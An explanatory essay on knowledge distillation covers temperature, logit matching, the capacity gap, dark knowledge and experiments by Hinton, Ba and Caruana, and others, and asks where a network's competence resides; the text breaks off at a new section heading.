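# What small models that mimic large ones reveal about where a network's competence resides

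## Teachers, students and soft targets

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher may be a single large network or an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. The student is usually much smaller. Engineers distil mainly to save memory and time, since a good student can run on a phone and performs nearly as well as its teacher.

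Distillation also has an unintended side effect, which is that a small network is often more accurate when it copies a teacher than when it learns from the original labels, even though the teacher learned from those same labels. The control is the label-trained student, which has the same architecture as the student but is trained on the original labels with no teacher. If the copying student is more accurate, the teacher must be adding something, and it is not obvious what. It is also not obvious where the large network's ability was, if a network a fraction of its size can learn it. Stating either question precisely requires some notation.

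### From an input to a set of probabilities

A classifier is a function. It takes an input, such as an image, and returns one number for each class it can choose between. These raw scores are the logits. They can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

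Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and T is the temperature, which divides every logit. T is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities without changing their order.

Training then measures how far the probabilities are from a target, usually with cross-entropy, −Σᵢ tᵢ log qᵢ, where tᵢ is the target probability for class i and qᵢ is the predicted one. A hard label puts 1 on the correct class and 0 on every other, so the loss reduces to −log of the probability predicted for the correct class. If the picture shows a dog, a student that gives 0.6 to dog and 0.4 to cat gets the same loss as one that gives 0.6 to dog and 0.4 to car.

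A soft target is the teacher's full set of class probabilities (or logits) for an input. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean note in their lecture slides, *Dark knowledge*, that with N classes, a hard label constrains the function by at most log N bits on average, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. A soft target has N − 1 independent numbers, each of which constrains the student.

The student is trained on a set of inputs called the transfer set. These inputs need no labels, because the teacher provides the targets. The transfer set can also be the teacher's own training data.

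### The distillation loss

The standard recipe comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. It mixes two cross-entropies, one against the hard label and one against the soft target. Write y for the hard label, p for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's, and α for a weight between 0 and 1:

L = (1 − α) · [−Σᵢ yᵢ log qᵢ(1)] + α · T² · [−Σᵢ pᵢ(T) log qᵢ(T)]

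The number in brackets after p or q is the temperature. The teacher and student use the same raised temperature in the soft term. The student uses its ordinary temperature of 1 in the hard term and after training. Many papers write the soft term as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This differs from the cross-entropy only by a quantity that depends on the teacher alone, so the student's gradient is the same.

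Researchers choose different values of α. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with considerably less weight on the hard labels. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, found that test accuracy rose with α on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, so they dropped the hard term. Frank and Davis (2026), in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, also dropped it. They compared the 2015 soft loss with seven later refinements, none of which consistently beat it, so analysis of the 2015 loss still applies to current practice.

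### What happens at high temperature

The T² looks arbitrary until one works out the gradient, the direction and strength with which the loss pushes each student logit. Take the soft term without its T² and call it C. The logarithm of qⱼ is zⱼ/T minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Differentiating −Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ with respect to one student logit leaves something very simple:

∂C/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ) / T

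The push on a logit is the gap between the two networks' probabilities, divided by the temperature. Now let T be large compared with the logits. Every exponent is then close to zero, where exp(x) is close to 1 + x. Writing vᵢ for the teacher's logits:

∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (1/T) · [ (1 + zᵢ/T) / (N + Σⱼ zⱼ/T) − (1 + vᵢ/T) / (N + Σⱼ vⱼ/T) ]

Hinton and colleagues assume at this point that each network's logits average zero on each input. Both sums disappear, both denominators become N, the two 1s cancel, and what remains is

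∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N T²)

Apart from the constant in front, this is the gradient of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)². So at high temperature, distillation becomes logit matching, a regression of the student's raw scores on the teacher's. The T² factor compensates for the soft gradient, which shrinks as 1/T². Without it, raising the temperature would also weaken the soft term relative to the hard one.

The zero-average assumption can go. Kim and colleagues took the limit without it and found that T² times the gradient tends to

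(1/N) · [ (zᵢ − z̄) − (vᵢ − v̄) ]

where z̄ and v̄ are the averages of the student's and the teacher's logits on that input. The student has to match how far each logit stands above or below the average, and the average itself is free. Chen, Wang and Chen (2021), in *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching*, reach a similar place by noticing that the gradients on the logits always sum to zero. They conclude that the average stays where it started, so that two networks with equal averages at the outset will match logits exactly. That seems too strong. Kim and colleagues measured the student's logit sums after training and found them drifting away from zero as T rose. The loss does not push on the average, but the logits share the layers beneath them, and changes there can move it anyway.

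At the other extreme, as T goes to 0, Kim and colleagues show that the suitably rescaled gradient depends only on whether the two networks rank the same class first. Raising the temperature therefore shifts the student from copying the teacher's top choice to copying its scores. One small student reached 72.9% accuracy at T = 1, 74.9% at T = 5 and 75.5% in the infinite limit, compared with 72.7% when trained on labels alone. Three of the five students tested did slightly worse at T = 1 than with labels alone.

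The algebra does not determine whether a high temperature is wise. Hinton and colleagues point out that distillation at moderate temperatures mostly ignores the teacher's very negative logits. The teacher's own training barely constrains these logits, so they may be noise or may hold useful information. *REDistill* (2026) gives about 4 as the usual temperature. Frank and Davis tested temperatures up to 40 on image classifiers and found that, with long training, accuracy tended to rise until about T = 10 and then level off. The high-temperature limit predicts such a plateau, since past some point raising the temperature changes only the scale of the gradient.

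Language models fit the same scheme, with each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as a class. Luong and Chen (2026) report in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* that the temperature has mostly been left at 1 for these models. Many recent methods also swap the two distributions inside the divergence, weighting it by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. Luong and Chen proved that both versions have the same logit-matching limit, but they behave differently away from it. When a student of about 0.1 billion parameters copied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion, tuning the temperature raised the standard version's average score for overlap with reference answers from 19.7 to 25.5, but the swapped version's only from 23.2 to 23.7.

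### A worked example

If a teacher gives three classes the logits 10, 20 and 30, the probabilities at temperature 1 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹, 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.99995, which for most purposes is a hard label. At temperature 10 the same logits give 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which clearly shows that the teacher ranks the second class above the first.

A student with logits 15, 15 and 30 gets the top class right but misses the order of the other two. The table gives the soft gradient on each of the student's logits, multiplied by T². Training lowers a logit if its gradient is positive and raises it if the gradient is negative.

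| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003 | −0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 10 | 0.64 | −0.90 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1.57 | −1.60 | 0.03 |
| Limit | 1.67 | −1.67 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the student would hardly ever correct its mistake. At 10, the gradient on the second logit is about 20,000 times larger, and by 100 the gradients are close to those of pure logit matching.

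The teacher's logits here come from *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, a 2014 paper by Ba and Caruana in which shallow networks learned to copy deep ones. Ba and Caruana trained their students directly on logits, partly because a student trained on the probabilities would concentrate on the third class and tend to ignore the rest, as the table illustrates. Their second argument is that if the teacher's logits on another input were −10, 0 and 10, the probabilities would be exactly the same, "yet clearly the teacher models the two cases very differently".

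This is not clear, because the two sets of logits differ only by a constant, 20. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp(c/T), so the factor cancels. This also holds at temperature 10, where −10, 0 and 10 again give 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the model is the map from inputs to class probabilities, the teacher treats the two cases identically. The constant does not affect any prediction, and the cross-entropy loss used to train the teacher did not constrain it.

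The remark can be defended if the spare constant is taken to reflect how probable the input itself is. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) uses it this way, measuring that probability by the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. On that reading, the first input would be about 485 million times as probable as the second. But Grathwohl and colleagues trained their networks to give the constant this meaning, and an ordinary teacher has had no such training. Its constant may still vary with the input in some regular way, and a student trained on raw logits has to copy it whether or not it means anything.

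Kim and colleagues come closest to testing whether the constant shared by all of a teacher's logits carries useful information. Their students did between 0.03 and 0.45 percentage points better when trained to match the raw logits than when trained with the infinite-temperature loss, which leaves that constant free. This is weak evidence that the constant matters, because the two losses as written also differ in scale.

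### Knowledge as a mapping

Logit matching predates the use of a temperature. Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil introduced the general method in 2006 as "model compression". *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras and colleagues, 2016) describes it as passing unlabelled data through a large, accurate model, collecting the scores, and training a small model to reproduce them. In the 2006 work, the teacher was an ensemble and the student was a single neural network, tested on eight two-class problems. The student performed about as well as the ensemble while being 1,000 times smaller and faster, and *Model Compression for Dynamic Forecast Combination* (2021) reports that it considerably outperformed the ensemble's best single member. Ba and Caruana used the method in 2014 to study what depth contributes to a network. A year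 later, Hinton and colleagues added the temperature and the mixture with hard labels, and called the result distillation.

They also suggested why so few people had pursued the idea. We tend, they wrote, to identify the knowledge in a trained model with its learned parameter values, which makes it hard to see how the model could change its form and keep its knowledge. They proposed treating the knowledge instead as a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors. In the slides, they said more bluntly to forget the models in the ensemble and "focus on the function".

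Hinton defines a network's knowledge as the mapping it learns from inputs to outputs. This definition suits distillation because it allows two networks with different numbers of layers and no weights in common to have the same knowledge. But it settles where knowledge resides by stipulation rather than by evidence. A student also never learns the whole mapping. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (Papamakarios, 2015) observes that a student much simpler than its teacher cannot in general match it everywhere, and can at best do so in the region of inputs that matters. Handwritten digits, for example, are a minuscule fraction of all possible greyscale images, so two networks can agree on every digit but rarely agree on the other images.

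### Where competence might reside, and what might pass across

Hinton's mapping is one of four things people can mean when they ask where a network's competence resides.

On the function sense, competence belongs to the input-output function, and any network that computes the function has the competence, whatever is inside it.

If competence means capacity, the range of functions an architecture can represent with some setting of its weights, then it belongs to the architecture. Ba and Caruana warn against inferring capacity from training results, because the complexity of a learned function differs from the size of network best suited to learning it.

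In the component sense, competence resides in particular internal parts, such as a circuit, which is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* that copying a teacher's final outputs gives no insight into its intermediate layers. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) therefore describes a method that trains selected parts of the student to resemble their counterparts in the teacher.

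In the training-signal sense, a network's competence comes from its targets. The same architecture trained on the same inputs performs better or worse depending on which targets it has to match.

There are three candidate explanations of what passes from teacher to student, and all can be partly true of the same student. The first, associated with Hinton, is that the student learns from information in the teacher's probabilities, especially the relative probabilities of the wrong classes, which he and his colleagues call dark knowledge. The second, more modest explanation is that the teacher helps by relabelling the data, replacing the original labels with cleaner, smoother or easier ones. The third and most ambitious is that the student acquires the teacher's features, the properties of the input that a network's internal activity represents, even though the loss compares only outputs.

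## What a small network can represent and what it can learn

Because the copying student and the label-trained student share an architecture, their difference in accuracy is informative even before anyone knows what the teacher adds. It supports an argument about capacity:

1. A small network trained on hard labels reaches a certain accuracy and stops improving.
2. A network with the same architecture reaches a higher accuracy when it learns from a teacher's outputs.
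3. A trained network is an architecture plus one setting of its weights, so a setting with the higher accuracy exists.
4. That setting was open to label training too, which adjusts the same weights.
5. So the small network could represent the better function all along, and what it lacked was a way to find it.

What a network can represent depends only on its architecture, but what it can learn also depends on the targets, the inputs and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). If the argument is sound, we can't explain a large network's accuracy by saying that only a large network can represent a function that accurate.

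Cybenko proved in 1989 that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any decision boundary, given enough units. The conclusion would therefore be unsurprising if the small network could grow without limit, but the experiments are interesting because they fix its size.

### Shallow networks on speech

Ba and Caruana made the case mainly on TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech in which the task is to identify the speech sounds, or phones. They trained shallow networks with one hidden layer, a deep network with three, and a convolutional network with a convolutional layer in front of three hidden layers. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at many positions in the input, so it can detect a pattern wherever it occurs. The teacher was an ensemble of nine convolutional networks, and the shallow students, or mimics, learned to match its averaged logits. Ba and Caruana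 compared the networks by phone error rate, which is roughly the share of sounds that a network gets wrong.

| Network | Targets | Parameters | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 8,000 units | Labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Shallow, 400,000 units | Labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Deep | Labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Shallow mimic, 8,000 units | Teacher's logits | 12 million | 21.6% |
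| Shallow mimic, 400,000 units | Teacher's logits | 180 million | 20.0% |
| Convolutional | Labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Teacher ensemble | Labels | 125 million | 18.5% |

The small mimic beat a deep network of the same size by 0.3 points, a lead I would not rely on with only 24 speakers in the test set. The gains over training on labels are larger, at 1.5 points for the small network and 3.6 for the large one. The large networks are also the better-matched pair, because both have a layer of 250 linear units before the hidden layer, while only the mimic has one in the small pair. This layer speeds up training and can only narrow the range of functions the network can represent.

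Ba and Caruana had no unlabelled speech to use, so they removed the labels from their 1.1 million training examples and used the same examples as the transfer set. Whatever the mimics learned therefore came, through the teacher, from labelled data that the label-trained networks also had. Ba and Caruana concluded that a better algorithm should be able to train accurate shallow networks on the original data. In a sense, training a large network on the labels and then distilling it into a small one is already such an algorithm, though an indirect one.

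Ba and Caruana attribute the failure of direct label training to overfitting. The shallow networks began to fit the quirks of their training examples before they had learned the accurate function, even with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to discourage this. Many settings of the weights fit the training labels, and label training reached one that did worse on new speech, so the problem was not simply that the optimiser got stuck.

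At about 1 million parameters, the shallow, deep and mimic networks were about equally accurate, as one would expect if they were too small to benefit from better targets. Ba and Caruana saw little sign that larger mimics were running out of capacity, since these kept improving with more accurate teachers. Still, no mimic matched the ensemble. The experiment shows that a shallow network can represent a function about as accurate as a deep network's, but not whether it can represent the teacher's own function.

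### The same argument on images

Ba and Caruana repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Their shallow network reached 78.2% accuracy when trained on the labels, 84.9% when trained to copy a convolutional network with 88.0% accuracy, and 85.8% when trained to copy an ensemble with 89.0% accuracy.

This resembles the speech result, but the comparison is much less controlled. The student had a convolutional layer, because networks without one did badly on images. It also had 70 million parameters, while Urban and colleagues put the single teacher at 2.1 million and the ensemble at 8.6 million. Unlike the label-trained network, it trained on a million extra unlabelled images.

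The extra images don't weaken the claim about capacity, because a setting of the weights exists regardless of how it was found. They do mean that the whole gain can't be attributed to the soft targets. The convolutional layer and the extra parameters weaken a different claim, that accurate networks need not be deep. The student was shallow, but it used about 33 times as many parameters as the single teacher.

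Urban and colleagues, including Caruana, repeated the experiment, controlling for the number of parameters, and concluded that accurate networks for this task do need both depth and convolution. They tuned every network by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next training settings to try. They trained 129 convolutional networks and combined 16 of them into a teacher with 93.8% accuracy. The students had between 1 million and 31.6 million parameters and all saw the same images in the same order.

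The best student without convolution reached 74.3% accuracy. One convolutional layer raised the best result to 87.7%, and four raised it to 92.6%. Adding parameters was a poor substitute for adding convolutional layers. The largest student with one convolutional layer was slightly less accurate than the smallest with two, which had about a thirtieth of the parameters. Adding layers without convolution did not help much, and students with five ordinary hidden layers did worse than students with two.

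Urban and colleagues also trained convolutional networks with 10 million parameters on labels alone, which gives a direct measure of what the teacher added.

| Convolutional layers | Labels | Teacher's logits | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 87.3% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 91.2% | 91.9% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 92.6% | 0.8 |

They suggest that shallow networks gain most from distillation because the internal representations they learn from hard labels generalise poorly. That may be right, but the deeper networks also had less room to improve, and the benefit does not shrink with depth when measured as a share of the gap to the teacher. With one layer, the label-trained network was 9.2 points behind the teacher, and distillation closed 29% of the gap. With four layers, it was only 2 points behind, and distillation closed 40%.

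The original argument therefore still holds in a weaker form. A student with four convolutional layers came within 0.2 points of the accuracy of the teacher ensemble's best single network, which had eight. When trained on labels, the same four-layer architecture fell a full point short of that network. So four layers were enough to represent a function of nearly that accuracy, but training on labels didn't find one.

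### Why failure proves less than success

A single setting of the weights is enough to show that an architecture can represent an accurate function, but showing that it can't would require ruling out every setting. A failed training run rules out very little. Urban and colleagues write that they might fail "only because we did not train the shallow nets well enough", so they put much effort into tuning. Tuning makes that explanation less likely but can't exclude it. They nevertheless judged it very unlikely that a shallow network without convolution could compete using 100 million parameters or fewer.

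A fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before, can represent any convolutional network if it is wide enough. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) explains that a convolution is an ordinary matrix multiplication in which most of the weights are zero and the rest repeat. Writing it out in full takes far more weights. The first layer of Urban and colleagues' best network has 76 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, and a fully connected version of that layer alone would need over 200 million weights. Their largest students had 31.6 million. Since a wide enough student could represent the convolutional network, 74.3% can't be the limit for fully connected networks in general. It could be the limit at that size, or it could be as far as the training method went.

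Bachmann and colleagues have since shown how much the training method matters. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with no teacher. After 100 passes through the training set, their better design reached 58.1% accuracy. With 5,000 passes and data augmentation, which randomly flips, crops and blends the training images, it reached 75.4%, a little above the best distilled student without convolution. It was larger than that student, with over 50 million weights, and had skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. A plainer design without them reached 72.3%.

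More labelled data made a far bigger difference. Bachmann and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 124 million parameters first on about 12 million labelled photographs from ImageNet-21k and then on CIFAR-10. It reached 94.2% accuracy, beating the 16-network teacher. A network of about 70 million parameters without skip connections reached 87.1%.

Augmentation was essential here too. A 74-million-parameter version reached 91.5% with augmentation during the first stage of training and only 69.9% without it. A convolutional layer treats a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears, but a fully connected network has to learn to do this from examples, which augmentation provides as shifted copies of the same picture.

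These networks show that accurate image classification requires neither convolution nor a teacher network. They don't refute Urban and colleagues' claim about shallow networks with a limited number of parameters, because none of these newer networks is shallow and the most accurate are much larger than the student networks from 2016.

### Whether a student needs soft targets

Ba and Caruana said that the algorithms available at the time could not train a small network directly to reach the better function, and that finding one that could would be a significant contribution. They did not say that soft targets are the only way for a small network to reach it.

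The 2023 results already count against "only", although Bachmann and colleagues' targets were not entirely hard. They blended pairs of images, which also blends the labels, and they used label smoothing, which moves some of the probability from the correct class to the others without using a teacher network. Smoothing made little difference, since leaving it out of the first stage of training lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 90.0% to 89.2%.

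Language models allow a better test, since there is enough text to train them for a long time with little repetition. The question also matters in practice, because developers increasingly use distillation to train the strongest small models, as *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with label training for models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. The label-trained models learned from the token that came next in the text, while the students learned only from soft targets, at a temperature of 1.

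A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data. The loss here is the cross-entropy on text that the model has not seen, so lower is better. For label training, the formula is

L(N, D) = E + (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᵍ

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is not fully predictable, and the other letters are fitted constants. As D grows, the term with B disappears, and what remains above E depends only on the size of the model. That remainder is an estimate of what limited capacity costs.

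For a student, the predicted loss has the form

L_S = L_T + h · r(N, D)

L_T is the teacher's loss. The term r shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, much like the bracket in the first formula. The factor h rises as the teacher improves, and also depends on the loss the same student would have reached if trained on labels. The formula predicts losses to within about 1%, but it is only an empirical fit. As written, it never predicts that a student will do better than its teacher, although some students larger than their teachers did.

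Distillation outperformed label training when the number of tokens was modest and the teacher was good enough. With enough tokens, label training caught up, and it overtook distillation unless the teacher was ideal for that student. Larger students need more tokens to reach this point because they keep benefiting from additional data. Busbridge and colleagues explain, in terms close to Ba and Caruana's, that distillation changes how the student learns but not the range of functions it can represent. With unlimited data, both methods should therefore reach the same best loss for a network of a given size. The fitted formulas agree with this for models from 100 million to 100 billion parameters, though this extrapolates well beyond any model they trained.

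For language models, then, soft targets seem to help a small network learn a function faster, though it would eventually learn the same function from labels. This advantage holds only if the compute used to train the teacher is left out. When Busbridge and colleagues included it, training on labels did at least as well for the same total compute. Distillation is therefore worthwhile when the large network already exists or will also serve another purpose.

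Image classifiers may behave differently. Busbridge and colleagues are unsure why their result appears to contradict a 2022 finding by Beyer and colleagues that distillation in vision works best when it continues for a very long time. One difference is that the vision students saw the same images many times, while the language students rarely saw the same text twice, and distillation tends to help more when data is scarce.

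### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Training on soft targets can also fail to find a function that the student can represent. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers as teachers.

| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error |
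|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | – | 30.24% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.24% | 30.57% |
| ResNet-34 | 26.70% | 30.79% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.85% | 30.95% |

Students did worse as their teachers got better, and all of them did worse than a student trained on labels. Researchers call this pattern the capacity gap. Distillation can still help despite the gap. On CIFAR-10, a small student had an error of 8.8% when trained on labels, 7.7% with a medium-sized teacher and 8.0% with a large one.

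Cho and Hariharan considered two explanations. Either the student copies the large teacher well without becoming more accurate, or it is too small to copy the teacher. The first can happen, and *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) argues that a student's error against its teacher can fall while its error on the task does not. Cho and Hariharan chose the second. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the small student disagreed with the medium-sized teacher on 6.3% of test images and with the largest teacher on 7.0%.

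I doubt that this shows a lack of capacity. If the student were too small to represent the larger teacher's function, it should also match that teacher less well on the training images, where it was trained to copy it. On those images, disagreement was 1.70% with the medium-sized teacher and 1.69% with the largest. For a second, deeper student, it rose only from 0.23% to 0.31%. These figures compare only the top class, so they could miss a poorer match in the rest of the probabilities. But students also fail to match teachers of exactly their own size, where capacity can't be the reason.

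Cho and Hariharan's remedy is stronger evidence against a simple limit on capacity. They noticed that distillation on ImageNet helped early in training and hurt later, so they stopped it partway and finished training on labels alone. With ResNet-18 as both teacher and student, the student's error fell to 29.01%. ResNet-18 could evidently represent a function that good, though neither training on labels alone nor distilling to the end had produced it. Ba and Caruana made the same kind of argument, but here training with soft targets throughout is one of the methods that fell short.

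The larger teachers still produced slightly worse students after this change, with errors of up to 29.45%. Stopping the teacher's own training early also helped. Distilling the large network into a medium-sized one, and then that one into the small one, did not help.

Busbridge and colleagues found a capacity gap in language models too. The gap depended on the teacher's loss, whatever combination of size and training had produced it. They therefore describe it as a gap in "learning capacity", which includes both the functions a network can represent and how well training can find them.

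They also proved that a gap can arise in a simplified setting. For example, suppose the target is a sum of 16 building-block functions, each with a coefficient of 1. The student can use only the first four blocks. The teacher and student are each limited to coefficients whose squares add up to no more than 4.

A teacher that also has only the first four blocks gives each a coefficient of 1, and the student copies it exactly. Both miss the other 12 blocks, so each has a squared error of 12. A teacher with all 16 blocks does best by spreading its budget evenly, with a coefficient of 0.5 on each, and its error falls to 4. But the student can copy only the first four of those coefficients, so its error rises to 13. If it had learned from the target directly, it could have had a coefficient of 1 on each of its four blocks and an error of 12.

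The student in this example is smaller than the better teacher, and that matters, but it could have represented a better function than the one it learned. The larger teacher traded some accuracy on the part of the problem that the student could handle for accuracy on parts that the student couldn't.

Busbridge and colleagues saw a similar pattern when small networks learned an artificial task that mixed easy cases with hard ones. The pattern appeared both when they made the teacher wider and when they kept its width fixed but trained it on more data.

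Later work has found the gap in some settings and not in others. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) cites reports of it in students trained on a teacher's written reasoning, where the targets are hard labels. It accepts that the gap exists but questions whether the usual tests show how much it matters in practice. *ForkLeft* (2026) reports the opposite trend for diffusion language models, which do not have to write text strictly from left to right. A student with 4 billion parameters gained 2.9 points on average from the weakest of four teachers and 4.9 from the strongest. This need not conflict with a capacity gap, because student performance can rise with the teacher's strength to a peak and then fall, and all four teachers may lie below that peak.

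*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that larger teachers helped less during a student language model's initial training. At 300 billion tokens, a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters improved the student's results by 4.3%, one with 3.8 billion by 3.5%, and one with 8 billion by 2.8%. The most helpful teacher had the same architecture as the student but had trained on more text. The two could represent the same functions, so the teacher's advantage must have come from its training.

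## Information in the probabilities of wrong answers

Hinton attributes the student's gain to useful information in the teacher's wrong-class probabilities. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of it being a carrot. They argue that these ratios show how a network tends to generalise. They called this information "dark knowledge" in their 2014 slides, but the term does not appear in the better-known 2015 paper.

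### Dark knowledge and softness

Suppose the correct class is c and the teacher gives class i the probability pᵢ. The total probability on the wrong classes is 1 − p_c, and each wrong class has a share of it:

rᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − p_c), for every i other than c

Dark knowledge is how a target divides probability among the wrong classes. Softness is how widely the target spreads its probability, regardless of which classes receive it. Suppose the target for a picture of a dog is 0.7 dog, 0.25 cat, 0.04 cow and 0.01 car. Swapping the numbers for cat and car leaves the target equally soft, but it now wrongly implies that the dog looks more like a car than a cat. A target with 0.1 on each wrong class is soft but has no dark knowledge. Label smoothing produces targets like this, so a rival explanation for why students improve is that softness itself helps.

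*Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) found that larger teacher networks spread probability more evenly over the wrong classes than smaller ones did, but that large and small teachers mostly agreed on which classes were similar.

In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues tested how much each property contributes. Their students had the same architecture as their teachers, so each teacher also serves as the label-trained student for comparison. For one set of students, they shuffled the teacher's probabilities among all the classes except its top choice, which preserves softness but destroys dark knowledge. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-100.

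| Parameters | Labels | Shuffled soft targets | Intact soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 18.25% | 17.84% | 16.95% |
| 16 million | 17.69% | 17.43% | 16.69% |
| 22 million | 17.16% | 16.84% | 16.36% |
| 50 million | 16.87% | 16.34% | 16.00% |

On average, the shuffled targets kept 38% of the gain. The other 62% probably overestimates what dark knowledge contributes, because shuffling also replaces the true similarities with false ones, which may do some harm.

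### How much a target can carry

A hard label for ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, but a soft target has no such limit, since nine real numbers can hold any amount of information if they are precise enough. It is more useful to compare the hard label with only the order of the probabilities. Ten classes have 10! possible orders, about 3.6 million, so the order can carry up to 21.8 bits, of which 18.5 concern the wrong classes. With 1,000 classes, a hard label can carry about 10 bits and an order about 8,500.

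*On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022) measures the information in a label by counting the comparisons it provides between classes. With ten classes, a hard label provides nine, because it places the input closer to the labelled class than to each of the others. A soft label provides 45 because it ranks every pair of classes. In the paper's simulations, soft labels helped most when there were few examples and many classes.

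These figures are ceilings, and much of the space can be redundant. If a teacher gives every dog the same probabilities, the student gains nothing new after the first dog. *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) separates the repeated part from the rest by writing a network's output for an image x of class j as

f(x) = μⱼ + δ(x)

where μⱼ is the average output for the class and δ(x) is the deviation for that image. The average holds general facts, such as that birds look somewhat like aeroplanes. The deviation holds what Hinton and colleagues had in mind when they described one handwritten 2 that looks more like a 3 and another that looks more like a 7. Some dark knowledge is also available without a teacher: *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) found an overlap of about 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a teacher's average wrong-class probabilities and the mistakes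 of a label-trained network.

### Handwritten digits

Hinton and colleagues first tried distillation on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Their teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units and was trained with dropout on images shifted by up to two pixels in each direction. It made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with two hidden layers of 800 units, trained without dropout or shifted images, made 146 errors. When the smaller network was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors.

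Distillation thus removed 72 of the 79 extra errors, although the student saw no shifted digits. Hinton and colleagues conclude that the soft targets transferred what the teacher had learned from the shifted digits. But soft targets also provide some protection against overfitting, and the label-trained student had none. A small network trained on labels with dropout and shifted images would have been a fairer control.

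Very small students could use less of the detail in the teacher's probabilities. With at least 300 units per layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, which suggests that these students did better when the smallest probabilities had little effect on the loss.

### Digits missing from the transfer set

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student made 206 test errors, of which 133 were on the 1,010 images of a 3. It therefore recognised 87% of the 3s without having seen one in training. It could learn about 3s only from the probability that the teacher assigned to 3 for images of other digits.

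Most of the errors occurred because the student's bias for 3s, a constant added to that class's logit whatever the input, was too low. The student had learned this low bias because the transfer set contained no 3s. Raising it by 3.5 reduced the total errors to 109, only 14 of them on 3s, so the student got 98.6% of the 3s right. The change also added 22 errors on the other digits.

In a harsher version, the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s. The student got 47.3% of the test set wrong, but its error rate fell to 13.2% after Hinton and colleagues lowered the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6. A network that could answer only 7 or 8 would get about 80% wrong.

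They chose both corrections to give the best performance on the test set. Fitting a single number to 10,000 images probably inflates the scores only slightly. The bigger problem is that choosing the number required labelled examples of the missing digits, which the student was supposed to do without. The 98.6% accuracy therefore depends on more than the soft targets. Still, changing a bias shifts the score for 3 by the same amount on every image, so it can't change how the images rank by that score. The student had to learn that ranking from the soft targets. The uncorrected 87% did not depend on the test labels.

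Harder images have given much worse results. *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) describes a similar test on CIFAR-10 with five classes missing, in which the student misclassified every image from those classes. On CIFAR-100, students correctly classified between 0.2% and 2.7% of the images from missing classes. The paper reports no bias correction, so low biases may explain part of the failure.

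An ordinary teacher's outputs hardly varied between training images of the same class, which left little image-specific information to pass on. Fine-tuning the teacher to make its outputs vary more raised accuracy on the missing CIFAR-100 classes to between 22% and 33%, and lowered the teacher's own accuracy by only 0.4 points.

### Speech with 3% of the data

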